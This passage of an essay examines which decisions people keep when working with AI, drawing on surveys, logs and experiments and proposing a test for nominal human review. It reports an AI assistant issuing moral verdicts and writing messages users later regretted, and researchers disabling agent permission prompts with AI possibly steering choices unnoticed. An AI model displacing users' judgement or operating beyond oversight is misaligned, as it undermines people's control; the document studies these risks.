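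AI advice could also narrow her options. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that society makes some ways of seeing oneself, such as the dutiful wife, much easier to adopt than others. A predictor trained on past careers might find few happy surgeons among women from the pupil's town because few had the chance to try. Bad advice from a predictor would also affect more people than bad advice from a parent, and the advice could make the predictor's own forecasts wrong. If it led 50,000 extra people into dentistry, pay would probably fall and some of them would be less satisfied than predicted.

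### When writing is part of the vocation

Someone who has found a vocation still has to decide which parts of the work to hand over to AI. In February 2026 Leo XIV, in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, urged priests not to prepare homilies with AI. He compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use, a reason that concerns the priest's formation. CP24's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing* (2026) reports that he also told them people want to see the priest's own faith. This second reason concerns the priest's standing, and it would still apply if AI wrote a better homily.

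The theologian Brad East argued in Christianity Today in 2023 that studying the Bible and writing sermons is the real work of ministry. He was responding to people who hope that AI will free pastors for that real work. In his view, study is supposed to change pastors, and writing is how they find out what they think. A sermon is also personal, because a particular human being is speaking from his own life. East accepts that ChatGPT might write a "better" sermon, but he thinks God calls pastors to be faithful, not eloquent. He allows commentaries because they help pastors study without writing the sermon for them.

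Preachers have used other people's sermons, though. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of homilies for clergy to read aloud, partly because many of them couldn't preach well. East answers a similar objection about creeds by saying that a pastor who recites one doesn't present the words as his own. By that reasoning, a pastor could read out an AI sermon if he told the congregation where it came from. He wouldn't be deceiving anyone, but he would still have skipped the week of study East thinks he owes them.

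Sister Hosea Rupprecht, a Catholic nun who writes about faith and media, explained in The Dialog in 2026 that she uses AI to outline projects with many parts so that she doesn't forget anything. She always writes the first draft herself. After editing it, she asks AI to make the sentences more active and accepts only some of the changes.

Her rule protects the stage at which she works out what to say, but an outline can settle much of that too. An outline for a guide with twelve sections may only be a checklist, but one for a sermon on the prodigal son that starts with the resentful elder brother already determines the subject. A preacher who wants to find his own subject should read the passage and make notes before he asks for an outline. AI editing carries less risk if he compares each change with what he meant.

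Whether drafting is part of a vocation depends on what the person has committed to do. Luther's shoemaker serves his neighbours by giving them good shoes, so a machine that stitches better helps him. East's pastor owes his congregation his own study and voice as well as a text, but he could let AI draft the appeal for a new church roof. East recognises that many pastors are exhausted and asks church elders to give them enough time to write.

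The same holds outside religion. A reporter whose vocation is exposing corruption might let AI draft an article from her notes while she goes to see another witness. But a novelist who writes to find out what she thinks about her father would defeat her purpose if she let AI write the draft.

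## How the boundary could be studied

Researchers can study which judgements people want to keep, who makes the choices when people work with AI, and how handing over part of the work affects decisions. They can't establish in the same way which judgements ought to stay human. Even if every scholarship applicant wanted a person to read their essay, people could still disagree about whether the committee owed them that.

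Evidence is still relevant to each kind of reason. Tests of accuracy are relevant to competence, and studies of lost skill are relevant to formation. Some reasons based on standing depend on what particular people want. If the alumni who elected the committee said they would be happy for software to pick the winners, the case for keeping the vote would be much weaker. A survey of the general public would matter less, because the public didn't elect the committee.

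### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person saw one randomly chosen use from each area and rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it.

| Area of life | Average answer |
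|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages don't show how much people disagreed. In mental health, 32% of the answers were "none" and 10% were "the entire amount", so no single boundary would suit everyone. The areas are also broad. People readily gave AI the whole job of scheduling an appointment or translating a text, but a high score for communication doesn't mean they would let it write a condolence letter. The 45 uses averaged fewer than 60 answers each, too few for reliable comparisons between individual tasks.

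People who worried that handing over a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted AI to do slightly less of it. Each step up the five-point worry scale was associated with an answer 0.077 points lower, so the most and least worried people differed by about 0.3 points, other things being equal. Trust in the AI agent mattered far more, at 0.473 points per step, or about 1.9 points across the scale. It made no significant difference whether people thought the task affected their own identity or the well-being of people they cared about.

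This suggests that people mostly keep tasks for themselves because they doubt that AI will do them well. If so, the boundary they draw will move as AI improves. But Wheeler and colleagues measured trust and preference in the same sitting, so the answers may partly reflect the same attitude. Most of the tasks also came from people's own lives, where nobody else has a claim to a human decision, so the survey was unlikely to detect standing reasons, such as those a defendant or a rejected applicant might have.

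Wheeler and colleagues also read 2,156 written answers about how people would want AI to do a task. The researchers describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of important decisions. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say. People may have taken this control for granted, since the question was about the AI's part in the work, not theirs.

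All 289 people had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* gives a more representative picture. It draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen home addresses. In total, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. On governing the country, 60% were against any role for AI and 27% were in favour. Opinion was more divided on choosing jurors, with 47% against and 33% in favour. Majorities accepted AI for forecasting the weather and developing medicines.

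These answers don't show people's reasons. Someone who wants no AI advice about God may expect a chatbot to get the theology wrong, or may think that only a fellow believer should give such advice. Pew Research Center did find that about half of Americans (51%) were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. It also found that 40% expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% expected it to make them better.

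At work, people are more willing to hand tasks over than this might suggest. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers to rate 844 tasks from their own occupations, after prompting them to think about job losses and how much they enjoyed each task. On average, workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, though only 17.1% in arts, design and media. The most common reason for favouring automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

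Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration between the worker and the AI each task would need, on a scale from none to essential, and put the same question to 52 AI experts. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of the tasks and the same level for 26.9%. The question was about what was needed "to complete this task effectively", so the gap does not necessarily show a wish to keep work human. The workers may have rated AI's competence lower than the experts did, or known more about the job.

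The experts' ratings are also becoming outdated. In early 2025 they judged human involvement essential for most tasks in only two of the 104 occupations, aerospace engineering and mathematics, and AI has since begun proving famous mathematical conjectures.

A better survey would separate doubts about the AI's competence from other objections. Half of the respondents could answer as usual, and the other half could first read that the AI system judges as well as the best human in the field. Suppose 73% of the first half and 55% of the second wanted no AI in some decision. The 18-point difference would measure how much of the opposition rested on doubts about quality, and the 55% would have some other reason. Some people wouldn't believe the premise, so researchers would also need to ask whether respondents accepted it.

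Interviews can show which parts of a task people give to AI and which they keep. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, 20 of whom used commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT. One used AI for grammar, tone and persuasiveness but not for legal substance. Another wrote each draft first and then had AI put it into the required format. A third avoided summaries of whole documents for fear of losing a critical detail, and instead used AI on passages already identified as problems.

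Participants differed most in how they read. Some read a document closely and then used an AI summary to check their understanding. Others began with the summary, and one said that AI "has taken over a huge portion of my reading". If asked in a survey whether they let AI summarise contracts, both groups would say yes, but only the first group forms its own view before seeing the AI's.

### Who proposed and who chose

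The decisions people want to keep may differ from those they keep in practice. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied this during the development of an AI model of that name. They analysed 769 task records from 56 people on the project, along with the logs of the AI agents those people used. The records list separately who proposed and who chose the options for a task's goal, its methods and the standard for accepting the result.

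AI's share of proposals ranged from 16.9% for goals to 55.4% for methods, while its share of final decisions stayed between 6.1% and 9.2%. The 55.4% counts only methods that a person then chose, and including those that AI both proposed and chose raises it to 64.6%. People made the final choice of goal 93.4% of the time, including in 144 of the 151 tasks that participants said would have been impossible without AI.

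According to these figures, AI did the preparation and people made the decisions. But the data come from the model's developers describing their own work, and people may overestimate how much they were in charge.

Self-report also can't detect steering. A researcher who carefully compares three methods suggested by AI and a colleague who takes the first one would both be recorded as "AI proposes, human selects". People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that AI's influence can go unnoticed.

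Other figures from the project suggest how closely people were involved. The AI's main output was substantially revised in 56.5% of tasks, nearly always by a person or after a person's feedback. When a task ran into trouble, human help allowed it to continue in 76% of cases, usually because someone supplied missing context or worked out what was wrong, and diagnosing a failed experiment requires some understanding of it.

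The typical number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each decision now rests on more work than one person can inspect closely. Many of the researchers had also switched off the permission requests that would have interrupted long runs, so the agents' authority depended on what was convenient. Guo and colleagues worry that human involvement could become a "placebo".

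A project could test for steering with a small change to its software. The agent would list its proposed methods in random order, and the log would record which one the researcher picked. With three methods on each list, a researcher who went only by merit would pick the top one about a third of the time. If she picked it 60% of the time, its position must have decided some of her choices. The test would miss a case where all three methods came from the same narrow idea. The project could check for that by asking a researcher who hadn't seen the list to suggest a fourth.

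### Evidence from conversations

Conversation logs let researchers study who decided what without relying on anyone's memory. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, covers 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025.

A small Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the AI would distort what the user believed, take over the user's value judgements, or take over actions that expressed the user's values. It also looked for signs that any of these harms had happened, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message. Software grouped descriptions of similar conversations, which let the researchers study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

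| What the AI might distort or take over | Conversations with a severe risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with a moderate risk, so harm to actions can be slightly more common than severe risk. Anthropic reports that milder cases were much more frequent, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

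Users mostly asked for the judgements and messages the AI gave them. They typed questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and the AI labelled a partner "toxic" or wrote a complete message to send. Some users sent the messages and came back upset, and some of them said, "It wasn't me."

The empty cell in the table is the hardest to interpret. The method detects harm to a value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. A woman who accepts the AI's verdict that her husband is manipulative, and goes on believing it, has no reason to report harm. The log would look the same whether she was right to accept the verdict or had given up her own judgement.

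Asking users if they were satisfied wouldn't solve this. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs they had acted against their own values, but people who had come to believe something false and acted on it remained pleased.

The model that rated the conversations was within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of the human in every case except the severe ones. The test therefore gives limited assurance about the rates in the table, which depend on telling severe cases from moderate ones.

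The rating scheme also assumes a view of where the boundary lies. It treats a conversation as free of risk if the AI helps the user to clarify her own values, and as riskier the more she relies on its moral verdicts. Someone who agrees with Enoch that people should sometimes defer to a better judge would rate some of these conversations differently. The study can therefore measure how often people cross the boundary, but only as the researchers defined it.

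### Moving automation from one stage to another

An experimenter can test what delegation causes by giving one group a system that only analyses information and another a system that also recommends what to do. Surveys and logs can't show this, because the people they cover chose for themselves which tasks to hand over.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues compared 18 experiments on automation, using the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues. When the automation worked, people generally performed better the more of the task it did, and their workload tended to fall. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation coped worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses were most likely when a system selected actions as well as analysing information.

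This is the best experimental support for the common rule that machines may prepare but people should decide. It gives a reason based on competence, and the strength of that reason depends on how often the system fails. Suppose that automating the choice raises people's scores by 10 points when the system works and lowers them by 40 when it fails. The gains and losses balance if the system fails one time in five. If it fails one time in fifty, automating the choice gives better results on average, though a hospital or an airline might still refuse if a single failure could kill someone.

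The rule may also not apply to language models. In the older experiments, a system that analysed information might show an operator where an aircraft was heading. A language model writes prose, and a summary that calls a witness "evasive" comes close to recommending that the reader doubt the testimony.

Few experiments with language models have varied the stage. In a 2025 experiment that Wheeler and colleagues describe briefly, Gaole He and two colleagues had 248 people use an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how well the user and agent did together. The trials with doctors mostly varied the quality or timing of the advice instead.

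Another way to divide the work is by subject. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, imagine an AI system that scores a document on several aspects, and a person who has time to assess only a few of them. Their method works out which ones she should choose. In the simplest case, the value of asking her about a single aspect is proportional to

*b*² × *V*

where *V* is how much her scores vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and *b* is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final result.

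A large gap between the AI's scores and a person's therefore doesn't necessarily call for human attention. If an AI system marks every scholarship essay ten points too high, the committee can subtract ten. But if it gives almost every applicant six out of ten for hardship, while the members' own scores range from two to nine, *V* is large and they should judge hardship themselves. They can let the AI judge spelling, even badly, if spelling hardly affects who wins.

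Tan and colleagues tried the method on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human assessments of three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as assessments of all ten. However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human scores from old reviews instead of collecting new assessments, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

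The method can find the aspects where a human adds information, but it counts people's attention only as a way to improve predictions. If an AI system could predict exactly what a judge would conclude from hearing the defendant, *V* would be zero, and by this method she would have no reason to hear him.

### An experiment with the scholarship committee

The scholarship committee needs to know whether its members still make real decisions when they work from AI summaries. An experiment could test this. All the numbers in the design below are invented.

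The researchers use 200 applications from past years, so no applicant can lose an award because of the study. They recruit people who have experience choosing scholarship winners and randomly assign each to one of three groups.

| Group | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| File first | The full application, then the AI summary |
| Summary first | The AI summary, with the full application one click away |
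| Recommendation | The AI summary and a recommendation, with the full application one click away |

The researchers also randomly choose which version of a summary each reader sees. Some versions contain a planted error, such as stating that an applicant worked five hours a week when she reported fifteen on her form. Readers can flag any summary that doesn't match the file. They know that AI summaries can contain mistakes, but the researchers tell them about the planted errors only afterwards, because a warning would make them more careful than they are at work.

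Suppose the readers in the summary-first group see 100 planted errors and catch 30. The catch rate is 30%, and its 95% interval is roughly

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.09

or 21% to 39%. This assumes that each catch is independent of the others, as it would be if 100 readers saw one error each. If ten readers saw ten errors each, a single careful reader could account for a third of the catches. With a correlation of 0.2 between one reader's results, the margin would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7, and the interval would run from 15% to 45%. It is therefore better to recruit many readers than to give a few of them more to read.

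A catch rate of 30% could mean that the review is nominal or that the errors were hard to spot. Comparison with the file-first group helps separate these explanations. If the file-first readers catch 75 of the same 100 errors, most of the errors could be found, and the summary-first readers missed them because they didn't look. If the file-first readers also catch only 30, the errors were too subtle to reveal much about either group. The researchers also have to count how often readers flag correct summaries, since someone who flagged every summary would have a perfect catch rate.

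Planted errors can't show whether an accurate summary sways a decision through what it emphasises. To test this, the researchers choose applicants near the borderline and prepare two further versions of each summary. Both contain only true statements, but one stresses the facts in the applicant's favour and the other the facts against her. In the recommendation group, the AI's recommendation changes to match the version shown.

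A reader who makes the decision herself would vote the same way whichever version she saw, because the file behind both is the same. No reader can judge the same applicant twice with a fresh mind, but the researchers assign the versions at random, so they can compare the two sets of votes. Suppose the summary-first group casts 200 votes on each version, and applicants receive 80% support with the favourable version and 20% with the unfavourable one. The difference is 60 points, with a 95% interval of about 52 to 68, or somewhat wider if the same readers vote many times. Unless some readers vote against a summary because it looks slanted, the choice of summary determined about 60% of these votes.

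The researchers should decide before they start what would count as nominal review. One reasonable rule is that review is mostly nominal if the version of the summary determines the outcome of more than half of the borderline votes and members who read the summary first catch less than half as many errors as those who read the file first. The invented results meet both conditions. If the difference between the two versions were only 10 points, and the summary-first readers caught 65 errors, the members would be making most of the decisions themselves, and the summaries would mainly be saving them time.

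Comparing the summary-first and recommendation groups would test whether the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found still holds. If the version determined 15% of the votes with a summary alone and 60% with a recommendation, the committee could keep the summaries and switch off the recommendations. If the figures were 60% and 65%, switching off the recommendations would change little, and members who wanted to decide for themselves would have to go back to reading the files.

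The study could add a group that reads summaries written by a human assistant, with the same errors and slant as the AI's. If this group did just as badly, the problem would be working from summaries, whoever writes them. A year later, everyone could judge new applications without summaries, which would show whether the summary-first readers had become worse at reading files.

People often take more care when they know someone is studying them, so a committee might also test itself during its normal work. The secretary could plant a few errors each year and correct them before the final vote. If the committee caught three out of ten in a year, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to be much use. At that rate, it would take ten years to reach 100 errors, and by then the committee would almost certainly be using different software.
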